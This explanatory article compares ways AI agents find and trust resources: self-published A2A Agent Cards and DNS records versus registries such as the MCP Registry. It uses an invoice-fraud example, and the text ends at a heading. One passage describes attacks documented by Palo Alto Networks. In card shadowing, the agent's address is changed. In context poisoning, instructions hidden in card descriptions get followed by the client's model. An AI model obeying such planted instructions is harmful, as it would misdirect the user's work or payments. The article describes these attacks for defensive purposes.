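# How AI agents should decide which online resources to trust: self-published discovery versus registries and certificate authorities

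## How AI agents find resources, and what has to be trusted

An AI agent is software in which a language model plans a step, acts through an outside tool or service, reads the result and repeats until the task is done. Some agents come with a fixed set of tools, while others look for resources as they work. A resource may be a website, a data source, a tool or another company's agent, and its publisher is the person or organisation offering it. Discovery means finding a resource and learning enough about it to use it. Agents also need a way to decide which resources to trust, because a fraudster can put up a web page or directory entry as easily as an honest firm can. Engineers have proposed two broad approaches. In one, each publisher announces its resources on its own internet domain, and control of the domain serves as proof of origin. In the other, a registry or certifying body admits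 resources, vouches for them and can remove them. Most of the specifications for both approaches date from 2025 and 2026 and are still drafts.

Suppose a manufacturer buys packaging from a supplier, and both companies use agents to handle the paperwork. To pay an invoice, the manufacturer's purchasing agent must reach the supplier's invoicing agent, check the amount and get the account number. The supplier owns the domain supplier.example, but a fraudster owns supplier-billing.example and runs an agent there that also answers questions about invoices. Payment technology does not help much at this stage, because a payment can go through correctly and still reach the fraudster. *The Emerging Agent Discovery Stack*, a community overview of the field, places the new payment protocols for agents above discovery because they assume that the agent has already found the right payee.

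### Five parts of discovery

*A Survey of AI Agent Discovery Mechanisms* (Jimenez, Feng and colleagues, 2026) divides discovery into lookup, name, description, trust and interaction. This division is useful because something different can go wrong at each part. The survey, by five authors at Ericsson, is an individual draft (version 00, 3 July 2026) submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The draft has no formal standing at the IETF.

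Lookup finds a candidate and returns a pointer to it, usually a name. The danger depends on where the agent starts. Jimenez and colleagues describe five situations: tools that a vendor bundles with the agent, tools on a company's own network, a known partner, a consortium whose members share listings, and open search across the internet. The purchasing agent ought to be dealing with a known partner. The manufacturer's contract with the supplier gives the domain, so lookup is close to trivial. If the agent instead searches the web for the supplier's invoicing service, or takes the address from the invoice itself, the fraudster may choose the starting point, and every later check can then succeed against the wrong name.

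The name is the stable label others use to refer to the resource, most often a domain name, and the trust mechanism later validates it. It can fail in two ways that need different remedies. The agent may have a genuine name that belongs to somebody else, such as supplier-billing.example. Or it may have the right name but reach the wrong machine because an attacker has tampered with the system that turns names into network addresses.

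A resource's description lists what it does, which protocols it supports, how to log in and which address to contact. In the A2A protocol, this description is a file called an Agent Card. The publisher normally writes it, so it is a claim by an interested party. It can also become outdated, and Jimenez and colleagues point out that such files give publishers no way to notify clients that fetched an earlier copy. If a supplier moves its invoicing agent on Tuesday, a purchasing agent with Monday's file will keep contacting the old address. This is harmless unless someone else takes over that address.

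The survey uses "trust" narrowly, to mean the mechanisms that show whether a client can rely on the name and the description. The usual failure is a check that proves less than people assume. Sometimes there is no check at all. Six of the fifteen discovery mechanisms the survey compares have a blank under trust, meaning that the designers left it out of scope or to some other system. At least one of the blanks is arguable. The survey lists no trust mechanism for the AGNTCY directory, a distributed directory, but *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) describes signed records in it.

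Interaction is the exchange between agents, in whatever protocol the description declares. An attacker might steal a login or intercept the connection. The supplier's real agent might also be compromised or quote the wrong account number, and discovery won't catch either problem. Some designs, such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect models to tools, go straight from a local configuration file to interaction, without resolving a name or testing trust in between. They rely on whoever wrote the file to have already decided what to trust.

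### What DNS, certificates, files and registries establish

Most proposals reuse existing web infrastructure, so their security depends largely on what that infrastructure can verify. The Domain Name System (DNS) translates a name such as supplier.example into a numeric address. An agent's computer sends the name to a resolver, a server that finds the address and keeps a copy for later requests. Engineers designed DNS in the 1980s with little thought for security. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the system, explains in *DNSSEC* that a resolver in the original design can check only that a reply seems to come from the address it queried, which attackers can easily forge. If the resolver stores a forged reply, it misdirects everyone who later asks for that name.

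DNSSEC fixes this problem by having the owner of a domain sign its DNS records with a private key and publish the matching public key. The operator of the domain one level up vouches for that public key, and so on up to a single key for the whole system. A resolver that follows this chain can verify that the records came from the domain's owner and were not altered on the way. DNSSEC does not check whether the owner is honest, so the fraudster can sign the records of supplier-billing.example and they will pass verification.

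Few domains have DNSSEC. APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026) puts validation at 36% and secure delegation at 7% in 2025. According to CircleID, an internet-infrastructure news site, validation is the share of users' queries that pass through a resolver that checks signatures, and secure delegation is the share of domains that have signatures to check. A publisher who relies on DNSSEC can sign its own domain, but it also depends on resolvers it doesn't control to check the signatures.

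When a client connects to a website over TLS, the protocol that encrypts ordinary web traffic, the server presents a certificate that ties a cryptographic key to a name. A certificate authority has signed the certificate, and the client accepts the signature because that authority is on a list that comes with the client's software. The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of certificate issuers and browser makers, sets the rules. Under its *About the Baseline Requirements*, an authority issuing a certificate for a domain name alone performs domain validation, which means confirming that the applicant registered or controls the name. An automated email exchange can be enough. For a certificate that also names an organisation, the authority checks the applicant's name and address with a government agency or a reliable database, and confirms that the person asking may act for the organisation.

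The fraudster can therefore get a valid certificate for supplier-billing.example without deceiving anyone, because the fraudster controls that name. Jimenez and colleagues make the more general point that a domain certificate does not by itself establish trust in the agent behind the domain. However, the two grades of certificate carry different machine-readable identifiers, reserved in CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, so the manufacturer could set its agent to pay only where the certificate names an organisation. Certificates also partly make up for missing DNSSEC. An attacker who forges a DNS reply for supplier.example still lacks a certificate for that name and will fail the TLS check, unless the forgery also misleads a certificate authority while it checks who controls the domain.

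A well-known URI is a fixed path on a website where software expects to find a particular file. *Well-Known Uniform Resource Identifiers (URIs)* (Nottingham, 2019) reserves the prefix /.well-known/ for such files, and sites already use it to publish information such as the contact details that security researchers need. A client that has a domain name can try the path without asking anyone where to look. Agents do not yet have a single path to try, and the Ericsson survey found three competing ones. Whichever path is used, trusting the file means trusting whoever controls the web server. Someone who breaks into the supplier's site can change the account details, and the site's certificate will still be valid.

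Registries are directories whose operators decide what to list. An agent can use one to find out which resources exist, which it cannot do with a well-known file. The MCP Registry, a central catalogue of MCP servers (programs that offer tools to models), checks that a publisher controls a GitHub account or a domain before listing an entry under that name. According to Singh and colleagues, it stores only descriptions of the servers and neither hosts nor scans their code. A listing shows who controlled the account or domain on the day of publication, which is close to what domain validation shows. Registries could have stricter admission rules, and some proposals, such as the Agent Name Service, add their own certificates.

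### Trust in two directions

The supplier's agent also needs to check who is contacting it. A stranger asking about the manufacturer's invoices may be a competitor looking for prices or a thief planning to report a payment that never happened. An arrangement may let an agent trust a resource without letting the resource trust its visitor, or the reverse. In A2A, as Singh and colleagues describe it, the server proves its identity with a TLS certificate, while the client logs in by whichever method the Agent Card requires, using credentials it must already have obtained elsewhere. This works for two companies with a contract, but a first-time visitor has no credentials to present.

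The purchasing agent also has two questions to answer: whether to trust the information it discovers, and whether to trust the entity that the information describes. *DAWN Requirements* (King and Farrel, version 01, 28 April 2026) separates the two and leaves the second out of scope, as does the charter of the working group that the IETF has since set up, *Discovery of Agents With Names* (IETF, 2026). The standards now in preparation aim to make the description authentic, but an authentic, unaltered description can still be of a dishonest seller. The client must still choose whom to deal with, a step that *Terminology for the Discovery of Agents, Workloads, and Named Entities (DAWN)* (Farrel, Yao and colleagues, version 02, 4 June 2026) calls selection.

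### Three tests

In fields such as health care and finance, Singh and colleagues want a registry to provide ways to verify that an agent is what it claims to be, detect tampering with its advertised capabilities, and withdraw access after a breach of trust. The first two help resist spoofing, which means passing off one resource, agent or publisher as another. An arrangement resists spoofing to the extent that the fraudster cannot trick the purchasing agent into believing that supplier-billing.example, or a doctored file on supplier.example, came from the supplier.

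Revocation means withdrawing a credential, a listing or a key so that clients stop trusting it. Someone must have the power to withdraw it and a reason to do so, and the news must then reach clients that hold old copies. For example, the DNS guidelines that APNIC describes recommend that resolvers keep copies of the record linking a domain into the DNSSEC chain for only 5 to 15 minutes around any change to it, so that the domain owner can undo a mistake quickly. The manufacturer's main concern is how many payments go out between the discovery of a fraud and the moment its own agent stops.

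Singh and colleagues do not ask about accountability, though it matters most to a company that has already lost the money. The company needs to be able to identify a person or organisation that has to answer for what happened. That could be whoever runs the fraudulent agent, or a registry or certificate authority that vouched for it carelessly. A certificate that names an organisation at least gives the manufacturer's lawyers someone to contact, which a certificate for a domain alone does not.

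### Who publishes, who vouches, who removes

Designers of these arrangements can make three choices independently: who may publish a resource, who vouches for it, and who can remove it. Debates tend to obscure this by treating designs as either "decentralized" or "centralized". In 2025, for example, Gaowei Chang asked a mailing list of the web standards body W3C to choose between well-known files, a central registry and something like a blockchain. Boston (2025), writing from Adobe, instead proposed a mixture in which registries hold only pointers and the authoritative description stays on the publisher's own domain. Boston worried that a registry holding complete records becomes responsible for all of them, so that malicious entries damage its authority, as had happened to the software registry npm.

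| Arrangement | Who may publish | Who vouches, and for what | Who can remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools bundled with an agent | The vendor | The vendor, for its own selection | The vendor |
| File on the publisher's domain | Anyone with a domain | A certificate authority, for control of the name | The publisher, or the domain registry by withdrawing the name |
| MCP Registry | Anyone who passes its account or domain check | The registry, for control of that account or domain | The registry's operator |
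| Pointers, as Boston proposes | Anyone with a domain | Domain ownership and the certificate | A registry can drop its pointer, but the file stays up |

Almost anyone can publish on their own domain, so supporters call this approach decentralized. But it still relies on DNS and certificate authorities. In *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards*, a December 2023 essay, Nottingham defines centralization as a state in which one entity or a small group can exclusively "observe, capture, control, or extract rent from" some function of the internet. The essay gives the top of DNS and the system of certificate authorities as examples of functions that need a central part. Nottingham also warns that efforts to decentralize often just move control elsewhere, such as to governance or deployment.

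DNS is a hierarchy, and self-publishers sit near the bottom of it. At the top is the root zone, a list of top-level domains such as .com and .edu. IANA maintains the list and assigns a manager to each domain on it, according to its *Root Zone Management*. There are only about 1,450 top-level domains, according to CircleID's *Why Most People Haven't Heard of the DNS Root Server System*, and the registries that run them fully control the names underneath. By APNIC's figures, .com alone holds 159.4 million names, or 42% of all domains. DNSSEC concentrates trust further, in one key that ICANN manages, which Arends (2026) calls the single trust anchor in *Root KSK Rollover 2026*. ICANN replaced that key on 11 October 2026, for only the second time, and its *Root Zone KSK Rollover* (2026) records no sign of widespread disruption.

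Central bodies also decide what self-publishers may do with their domains. Several national registries automate the upkeep of DNSSEC keys, but the registries for .com and other generic domains need ICANN's approval to do so. Many engineers accept ICANN's role because a global naming system needs one agreed answer to each query and ICANN involves many parties in its governance. Others, as Nottingham notes, reject its oversight as illegitimate. Nottingham suggests judging such dependence by how hard it would be to switch, a test proposed for service outages that applies equally well here. The supplier can change its certificate authority in an afternoon, but it can leave the registry that runs its top-level domain only by giving up the name its customers know. It has no practical alternative to the root.

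## The case for publishing on one's own domain

The supplier's website and email already depend on its domain name. People who favour self-publication want its agents to depend on the same name, so that the supplier has no other organisation to join or obey. *AI Agent Discovery (AID) Problem Statement* (Mozley, Williams and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case for this. Two of its four authors work at Infoblox, which sells DNS software, and one works at Deutsche Telekom. Version 01 of the draft is dated 16 April 2026, and the IETF now lists it as expired.

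Companies work under different laws on matters such as where data may be stored, and Mozley and colleagues think each company should decide for itself what to announce about its agents. They argue that a single directory of all public agents would make every company follow one operator's rules, and that a hostile operator could withhold its competitors' listings. If that directory went down, agents everywhere would also stop finding new partners, so the authors call any design with such a bottleneck "inherently unsuitable".

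The third argument is that the infrastructure already exists. A new discovery protocol would need its own governing body, security model and tools. A few companies would probably run it at first, bringing back the centralization its designers hoped to avoid. Mozley and colleagues have similar doubts about blockchains, which they consider slow, costly and poorly connected to existing systems. *Proposed New DNS Resource Record Types for AI Agent Discovery*, a September 2026 CircleID post by four Verisign authors, adds that domain names have identified internet services for more than thirty years, through several changes of technology.

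Agent Community's *Comparison with Alternatives* makes the case from a small publisher's point of view. To list an agent in a registry, the publisher needs approval or at least has to sign up, and the registry can later delist the agent. A DNS record works as soon as its owner adds it. The group, which promotes one of the DNS designs described below, grants that registries are better for browsing, since they can offer reviews, verification badges and search by capability.

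Infoblox and Verisign, which runs the .com registry, would both gain business if agents relied on DNS. Their argument is weakest where it treats DNS as having no gatekeepers, because the supplier already depends on a domain registry. It is stronger if it claims only that a compulsory directory of agents would add a second gatekeeper, which might have its own agents to promote.

### Fetching an Agent Card

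The simplest form of self-publication is a file at a well-known path, and the best-known such file is the Agent Card of the A2A protocol. A2A lets agents built by different companies pass work to one another. Google created it and gave it to the Linux Foundation, and its version 1.0 dates from March 2026. According to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, a card must have eight fields. A minimal card for the supplier's invoicing agent could look like this:

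```
{
  "name": "Supplier Invoicing",
  "description": "Answers questions about our invoices",
  "version": "2.1.0",
  "skills": [
    { "id": "invoice-status",
      "name": "Invoice status",
      "description": "Reports the amount owed and where to pay",
      "tags": ["invoices"] } ],
  "supportedInterfaces": [
    { "url": "https://agents.supplier.example/a2a",
      "protocolBinding": "JSONRPC",
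      "protocolVersion": "1.0" } ],
  "capabilities": {},
  "defaultInputModes": ["text/plain"],
  "defaultOutputModes": ["application/json"]
}
```

The manufacturer's purchasing agent would use it as follows.

1. It takes the name supplier.example from the contract and requests the file at https://supplier.example/.well-known/agent-card.json. The TLS certificate shows that the reply came from a server entitled to use that name.
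2. It reads the card and rejects it if a required field is missing.
3. It goes through the listed interfaces, which the publisher has put in order of preference, and picks the first one it can use. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now houses A2A, explains that a client should stop if none fits.
4. If the card has a signature, the client can check it.
5. It finds out from the card which kind of login the supplier's agent requires, gets the credentials by some other route, and sends its first message. It marks the message as version 1.0, because the server will otherwise assume the older version 0.3.

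The third step carries the most risk because the address in the card may be on any domain. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes two attacks that the security company Palo Alto Networks has documented. In shadowing, an attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the address, so the client sends its work to the attacker. In context poisoning, the attacker hides instructions in the card's descriptions. The client's language model reads the descriptions to decide what to do and may follow the hidden instructions.

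### What a signature on the card proves

A2A has supported optional card signatures since version 0.3, and version 1.0 specified the exact procedure. Reordering a card's fields or changing its spacing leaves its meaning intact but would break a signature over the raw text, so the publisher first converts the card to a standard layout, then signs it with a private key and attaches the signature. The signature's header identifies the key and can give a web address for its public half. The client removes the signature, converts the rest of the card to the same layout, fetches the public key and verifies the signature. The check fails if anyone has altered even one character of the invoicing agent's address.

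A successful check proves that whoever holds the private key signed exactly this card, but it does not identify the key holder. The fraudster can sign the card on supplier-billing.example with its own key, and the signature will be valid. Ghumare therefore advises clients to verify the signature first and then decide separately whether to deal with the organisation behind the key.

The protection a signature gives depends heavily on where the client gets the key. If the supplier keeps its public key on the same web server as its card, an intruder on that server can replace both. For this reason, a guide to a related format, specification.website's *Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD)*, warns that a signing identity served from one's own site is weaker than it looks. The signature protects the manufacturer much more if it learned the key some other way. For example, the two companies could print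 the key's fingerprint in their contract. An intruder on the web server would then also have to steal the private key, which the supplier can keep elsewhere.

Signatures are also useful once a card leaves its publisher's site. TLS protects a card only while it travels from the server to the client. *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for the agent software framework AG2, points out that a signature stays with the card, so a client can still check it on a copy from a cache or a registry. A registry could then distribute the supplier's card but could not change it unnoticed.

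However, signing cards and checking signatures are both optional in AG2, and *A2A agent card*, a guide from the website-auditing company Lumar, treats unsigned cards as acceptable. An attacker who can alter a card can also delete its signature, and a client that accepts unsigned cards will not detect the change. Signing therefore protects the manufacturer only if it instructs its agent to refuse an unsigned card from a supplier that normally signs.

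### Hosts with several agents

The basic A2A scheme, with one card at one path, is designed for one agent per host. A supplier with separate agents for invoices, orders and returns would need a separate host name for each. Jimenez and colleagues describe an alternative that A2A now offers, which uses the api-catalog file, an existing standard format (RFC 9727) for listing a site's APIs (the interfaces through which other programs use its services).

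The supplier puts a list at /.well-known/api-catalog, and each entry links to one agent's card. The purchasing agent fetches the list, chooses the entry for invoices and then follows the five steps above from that card. This adds a request and another file that an intruder could edit to change which card visitors see.

### Directions in DNS

Several drafts would put the information needed to reach an agent in DNS, next to the domain's existing address records. Agent Community argues that this is faster, because a DNS lookup takes a single small packet while fetching a file requires an encrypted web connection. This saves little time, because the client needs an encrypted connection to the agent anyway. A better reason to use DNS is that DNSSEC signatures can protect a record all the way from the domain's owner to the client, whereas TLS authenticates only the server that delivers a file.

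#### DNS-AID

The authors of the problem statement, joined by an engineer from Amazon, have their own design, which they set out in *DNS for AI Discovery* (Mozley, Williams and colleagues, 2026). Version 02 dates from 27 May 2026 and reached its expiry date on 28 November. The design, DNS-AID for short, uses SVCB records, a type that the IETF standardised in 2023 for telling clients how to connect to a service. A record for the supplier might read:

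```
invoicing.supplier.example. 3600 IN SVCB 1 . (
    alpn="a2a" port=443 ipv4hint=192.0.2.10
    well-known=agent-card.json
    cap-sha256="Kq3vT0..." )
```

The first line names the agent and lets resolvers keep the record for 3,600 seconds. The dot after the 1 means the agent runs under the same name as the record. A company whose agent runs elsewhere would put the hosting provider's name there. The next line gives the protocol, port and numeric address, so the client can learn how to connect from a single query. The last two lines give the card's file name and a fingerprint computed from its exact contents. A client must refuse a card that does not match the fingerprint, so an intruder would need control of both the supplier's web server and its DNS records to change the card unnoticed. However, the supplier has to update its DNS record each time it edits the card.

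If the purchasing agent knows the supplier but not which of its agents to contact, it queries _index._agents.supplier.example. The answer points to the supplier's own list of agents. Mozley and colleagues leave the format of that list to other standards.

The supplier can also publish a fingerprint of its TLS certificate or key in DNS, a technique called DANE. The client compares this fingerprint with the certificate the server presents or, if it finds no fingerprint, checks the certificate against its list of certificate authorities as usual. Mozley and colleagues think DANE should not be compulsory by default on the open internet, because too few domains use it.

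Mozley and colleagues have also relaxed their position on DNSSEC. In version 01, from March 2026, they required it for every public zone that lists agents and told clients to ignore unsigned records. In May they only recommended it. The March rule would have excluded the great majority of publishers, whose domains are unsigned. Under the May version, a client that looks up an unsigned domain has only the certificate check to protect it from forged records.

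The May version also forbids clients from treating authentic records as a sign that an agent is trustworthy. Mozley and colleagues leave that judgment to reputation systems, attestations and company policy.

#### AID

Despite the similar name, Agent Identity and Discovery (AID) is a separate design. Its author, Balazs Nemethi, founded Agent Community. The current draft, *Agent Identity and Discovery (AID)* (Nemethi, 2026), is version 00 under a new file name, from 2 September 2026, and defines the second generation of the format. AID uses a TXT record, which can hold any short text, at the name _agent under the publisher's domain:

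```
_agent.supplier.example. 300 IN TXT (
    "v=aid2;p=a2a;a=oauth2_code;"
    "u=https://agents.supplier.example/a2a;"
    "k=<public key>" )
```

The letters stand for the version, the protocol, the kind of login, the agent's address and an optional public key. The client must query the exact name it was given. If it finds no agent record at eu.supplier.example, it must not try supplier.example instead. If it finds two valid records of the same version, it must give up rather than choose one. These rules prevent a client from guessing and reaching an agent the publisher never meant for it.

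When the record contains a key, the client must test the agent before using it. The client sends a request to the address in the record, the agent signs its reply with the matching private key, and the client checks the signature against the key from DNS. If the supplier stops paying for a hosting account and a stranger takes over the address, the stranger could get a valid certificate for it but would fail this test. The test does not protect against someone who can edit the supplier's DNS records, because that person can also replace the key. A client that has saved the old key can still detect the change.

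Nemethi also notes that anyone can copy the supplier's address and key into another domain's record, and the supplier's agent will pass the test for that domain too. The fraudster could do this to make supplier-billing.example look like part of the supplier's business. The 2026 format therefore adds domain binding. The client states the domain it looked up, and the agent, if it agrees, signs a reply tied to that name. By default, clients ask for this but accept a reply without it. Nemethi also defines a strict setting that requires the key, DNSSEC and domain binding, and turns off the fallback to a well-known file. A manufacturer sending large payments would want the strict setting, but could use it only with suppliers that have set up all three.

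Nemethi chose TXT records for practical reasons. In March 2026, Nemethi told an IETF mailing list that a survey of 31 DNS providers had found that about a third, including Azure DNS, DigitalOcean and Namecheap, could not publish the SVCB records that DNS-AID needs. Microsoft's Windows DNS Server could not serve them either. The sample is small, and the survey's author had a design to defend. Still, Mozley and colleagues accept that some providers lack SVCB support and mention TXT records as a possible fallback. They mainly object that a TXT record has no field for an agent hosted on another company's domain. AID avoids this problem by putting a full web address in the text.

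#### Verisign's record types

Verisign's engineers would create new record types made for agents. Seethiraju, Thakar and colleagues (2026), in *DNS-Based Agent Naming (DAN)*, propose two of them in version 00, dated 5 June 2026. An AIDISCA record describes one agent:

```
invoicing._agents.supplier.example. 60 IN AIDISCA (
    1 3 1 1 "invoice-status,payment-details"
    "https://agents.supplier.example/a2a"
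    9F27C1D4... )
```

The first number stands for the agent's protocol. The next three specify how the client should use the fingerprint at the end, under the rules of DANE. In this example, they mean that the fingerprint is of the server's own public key, so the client can accept that key without a certificate authority. The record also contains the agent's skills, described in the publisher's own words, and its address. The second record type, AIINDEX, lists the names at which a domain has AIDISCA records, and the domain's owner decides which agents to include.

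AIDISCA puts everything in one record so that a client gets both the address and the fingerprint, or neither. With separate lookups, one could fail without the other, and a client that got only the address would have to decide whether to connect without the fingerprint.

Publishers would have to wait for DNS providers and software makers to support the new record types. Many providers have yet to add SVCB, which has been a standard for three years. DANE also works only on domains with DNSSEC, which are still rare. AID requires the fewest changes to existing systems and could spread fastest. Verisign's design gives a client more information to check in a single answer, but only a small minority of publishers could offer it today.

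### How many sites publish

The only sizeable count of Agent Cards is in *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A* (Lane, 2026). Kin Lane's catalogue, APIs.io, lists companies that offer APIs. In July 2026, Lane requested a card from each of its 22,341 host names, at both the current path and the one A2A used before version 0.3. 20,185 hosts answered, and 65 providers, about 0.3%, had a card. Companies that publish APIs are more likely than most to have agents, so the share across the whole web is probably lower.

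Lane also graded the cards and found that only 10 of the 65 passed every check for version 1.0. This result is less reliable than the count, because one of the faults Lane lists is using the field supportedInterfaces instead of additionalInterfaces. According to both Ghumare and specification.website, supportedInterfaces is the correct field in version 1.0, so some of the cards Lane failed may have been up to date. The confusion shows how hard it has been to keep up with a format that has changed twice in a year.

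Several of the cards that passed led to MCP servers rather than A2A agents. Lane concludes that publishers want a standard way to describe what they offer and have adopted the Agent Card because it is the best-known one. Lumar describes the cards as still rare on the open web but standard inside the agent platforms that Microsoft, Amazon and Google sell to businesses.

No comparable count of domains with AID or DNS-AID records seems to exist. According to APNIC's 2025 figures, 7% of domains are signed with DNSSEC and 36% of queries are checked. If signing and checking are unrelated, DNSSEC protects roughly one in forty combinations of user and domain. A company that runs agents can improve its own protection by choosing a resolver that checks signatures, but it still depends on its suppliers to sign their domains.

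### Objections and replies

Self-publication only helps a client that already knows which domain to check. A manufacturer that needs a new source of cardboard can't query DNS for "cardboard", and it can't fetch a well-known file without knowing whose file it wants. Mozley and colleagues leave such searches out of their design. They expect other services to collect companies' lists of agents and make them searchable, as search engines do with web pages. In an example from their March version, the client asks a reputable registry for candidates, picks one, and then gets the final connection details from that company's own DNS.

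Under this division of labour, a registry could leave the supplier out of its results, but it couldn't send the supplier's existing customers to a different address. A new business, however, depends on strangers finding it. If nearly all of them come through one search service, being dropped from that service would hurt about as much as being dropped from a central registry, even though the business's own files stay up. The promise that no operator can exclude a publisher is therefore much stronger for companies that already have customers.

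Another drawback of self-publication is that earlier visitors get no notice when a file changes. Jimenez and colleagues contrast this with directories whose entries expire unless the agent renews them. Self-publishers can partly remedy the problem by limiting how long clients may keep a copy of a web file or DNS record, and an AID record can include a date after which the agent will no longer be in service. Clients can also fetch the card again before doing anything important, since an extra request is trivial compared with a mistaken payment. The problem then remains mostly for clients that save an address once and never check it again.

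Another complaint is that there are too many file names. Jimenez and colleagues report that the expert who reviews requests for well-known names described filings for agents.json, ai.txt and /.well-known/ai at an IETF meeting in early 2026, none of which came with a real specification. Other groups have added agent-descriptions, agent-discovery.json and, more recently, ai-catalog.json. A2A changed its file name in July 2025. A year later, 15 of the 65 providers that Lane found still had their card only under the old name, so a client that follows the current version won't find it.

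In the DNS designs, a record tells the client which file to fetch or where to connect, but the client must still know where in DNS to look, and the designs differ on that too. AID uses _agent, DNS-AID uses _index._agents for a company's list, and Verisign's engineers recommend _agents for individual agents and the top of the domain for the list. Until there is a standard or one design clearly prevails, a client must try several places to find every self-published agent. The IETF's new working group has only just started.

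Finally, some publishers have no domain of their own. A craftsman may sell only through a marketplace, and a hobbyist may share a tool from an account on a code-hosting site. For publishers on a hosted platform who can't edit DNS, Agent Community recommends AID's fallback to a well-known file. The fallback requires a whole host name, such as shop.platform.example, and the ability to place files at its root. A publisher whose page is at platform.example/shop can't use it, because well-known files belong to the whole host and only the platform can add them.

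The platform can also publish on its customers' behalf. In their March version, Mozley and colleagues describe a software company that lists each customer's agents under a name such as customer1._agents.saas.com. The customer then needs the platform's permission to appear and loses the listing if it leaves. It is no freer than it would be in a registry, and may be worse off than in the MCP Registry, which accepts a GitHub account in place of a domain. Buying a domain is cheap and solves the problem for anyone able to manage one. Publishers without their own domain still need a platform's permission, so they don't have the freedom that Mozley and colleagues describe.

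## The case for central registries

A registry collects entries from many publishers, so the manufacturer's agent can search it for cardboard without already knowing a supplier's domain. Jimenez and colleagues describe this as a trade-off in which each host gives up some autonomy and clients can search across domains.

Supporters also argue that if every entry passes through one operator, that operator can check it before publishing it, remove it later, and keep a record of who submitted it. By contrast, nobody has to approve a card that the fraudster puts on supplier-billing.example, and once the fraudster takes it down, there may be no copy left to show the police.

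*AgentHub* (Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues, 2025) points out that operators of older software registries have used these powers to very different degrees. Maven Central, a registry of Java packages, requires a cryptographic signature on every package. Apple reviews apps by hand before admitting them to its store, and app stores can disable a malicious app remotely. npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, lets anyone publish immediately. The official MCP Registry is much closer to npm than to Apple's store.

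### Submitting a server to the MCP Registry

MCP gives an agent no way to find servers. The Model Context Protocol project (2025) launched a registry in September 2025 to provide one. Publishers maintain their own entries, which marketplaces and companies copy. According to the project's overview, *The MCP Registry*, the registry's main backers include Anthropic, GitHub, Microsoft and PulseMCP, which runs a directory of servers.

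Suppose the supplier wants to offer its invoicing service as an MCP server. It would go through four steps.

1. It makes the server publicly available. If customers install the software themselves, the supplier first uploads the package to npm or a similar registry, as a Model Context Protocol tutorial explains, because the MCP Registry holds only descriptions. If the server runs on the supplier's own machines, outsiders must be able to reach it. The registry does not accept servers on private networks.
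2. It writes an entry in a file called server.json.
3. It proves that it controls the name in the entry.
4. It runs a publishing command. If the automatic checks succeed, the entry appears in the registry.

A short entry could look like this:

```
{
  "name": "example.supplier/invoicing",
  "description": "Reports amounts owed and where to pay",
  "version": "1.0.0",
  "remotes": [
    { "type": "streamable-http",
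      "url": "https://agents.supplier.example/mcp" } ]
}
```

The first half of the name is the supplier's domain with its parts in reverse order. The Model Context Protocol documentation on authentication lists three ways publishers can prove that they may use a name.

A publisher who signs in with a GitHub account can use names that begin with io.github and the account name. To publish under an organisation's name, the publisher must be one of its owners on GitHub. Ordinary membership used to be enough, so any member could overwrite the organisation's entries.

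With DNS, the publisher creates a pair of keys and puts the public key in a TXT record at the top of its domain. When the publisher logs in, its software signs the current time with the private key, and the registry checks the signature using the public key in the record.

The third way uses the same kind of key, but the publisher puts it in a file on the web at /.well-known/mcp-registry-auth. The registry fetches the file without following redirects, so the check fails if that address forwards to another site.

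The fraudster can pass these checks for example.supplier-billing/invoicing, just as they can get a certificate for that domain. The official requirements, which Glama (2026) reproduces, also include a check that the publisher owns the package an entry points to, and they limit which package registries the entry may use.

### What the maintainers review and remove

The MCP Registry's maintainers leave security scanning to the package registries, which hold the code, and to the marketplaces that copy the entries. *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* warns users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation". The maintainers remove illegal content, malware, spam and servers that do not work, but they won't remove a server for being badly written, having security flaws or duplicating another one.

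The Model Context Protocol project's terms of service for the registry, effective 2 September 2025, forbid entries that falsely imply a connection with somebody else. The fraudster's invoicing server would clearly break that rule. But the moderation policy does not list impersonation as grounds for removal, so the supplier would have to argue that the entry is illegal or counts as spam. The supplier would at least have someone to complain to. According to the project's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it should report the server to the package registry and open an issue on GitHub.

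To remove an entry, the maintainers change its status to "deleted". The entry normally stays readable through the registry's programming interface, so marketplaces can see the change and remove their copies. The maintainers erase the text only in extreme cases, such as when publishing it would be unlawful.

As of May 2026, publishers could not delete their own entries. They also can't edit a published version and have to submit a new one instead. Pautsch and colleagues give an example of why a registry might want such rules. In 2016, a developer withdrew a tiny package called left-pad from npm, and thousands of software projects that depended on it stopped building.

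Fixed versions also leave a history that outsiders can study. For *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), Kraishan collected 72,606 version records for the 21,643 servers in the registry in August. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 370 had moved their address to a different host while keeping the same name. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. The same study of self-published Agent Cards would be possible only if someone had saved the old ones.

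However, the history omits tool definitions, which matter most to an agent. An MCP server provides these definitions to the language model to describe which tools it has and what each one does. The supplier's server could change the description of its payment tool tomorrow, and its registry entry would look the same.

The ban on broken servers also seems to have had little effect. For *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026), Afsar randomly selected 400 servers that users install through npm and tried to start each one once. Of these, 195 (48.8%) responded properly, 150 (37.5%) failed to start, 53 needed login details that Afsar did not supply, and two had no package available. Some of the failures may have been temporary, and the sample represents only about three-tenths of the registry.

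### Size and status

The registry has grown too fast for people to review by hand. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, counted 3,510 active servers on 30 April 2026 and 18,966 on 28 July. Afsar counted 24,135 on 22 August, after the registry had gained about 195 a day over the summer. The *Registry Charter* of April 2026 lists four active members of the working group that runs the registry.

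The latest figure is much higher but less certain. AgentMarketIndex's *MCP servers ranked by measured installs* gives 78,140 servers on 5 December, nearly all from the official registry. If that figure is comparable with Afsar's count, the registry has gained more than 500 servers a day since August. That growth is possible, but the site may also count differently.

The project still describes the registry as a preview and warns that it may reset the data before full release. The charter sets no date for a stable version. The project aims for 99.9% availability, which would allow just under nine hours of outages a year, but does not guarantee it.

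### How marketplaces use the data

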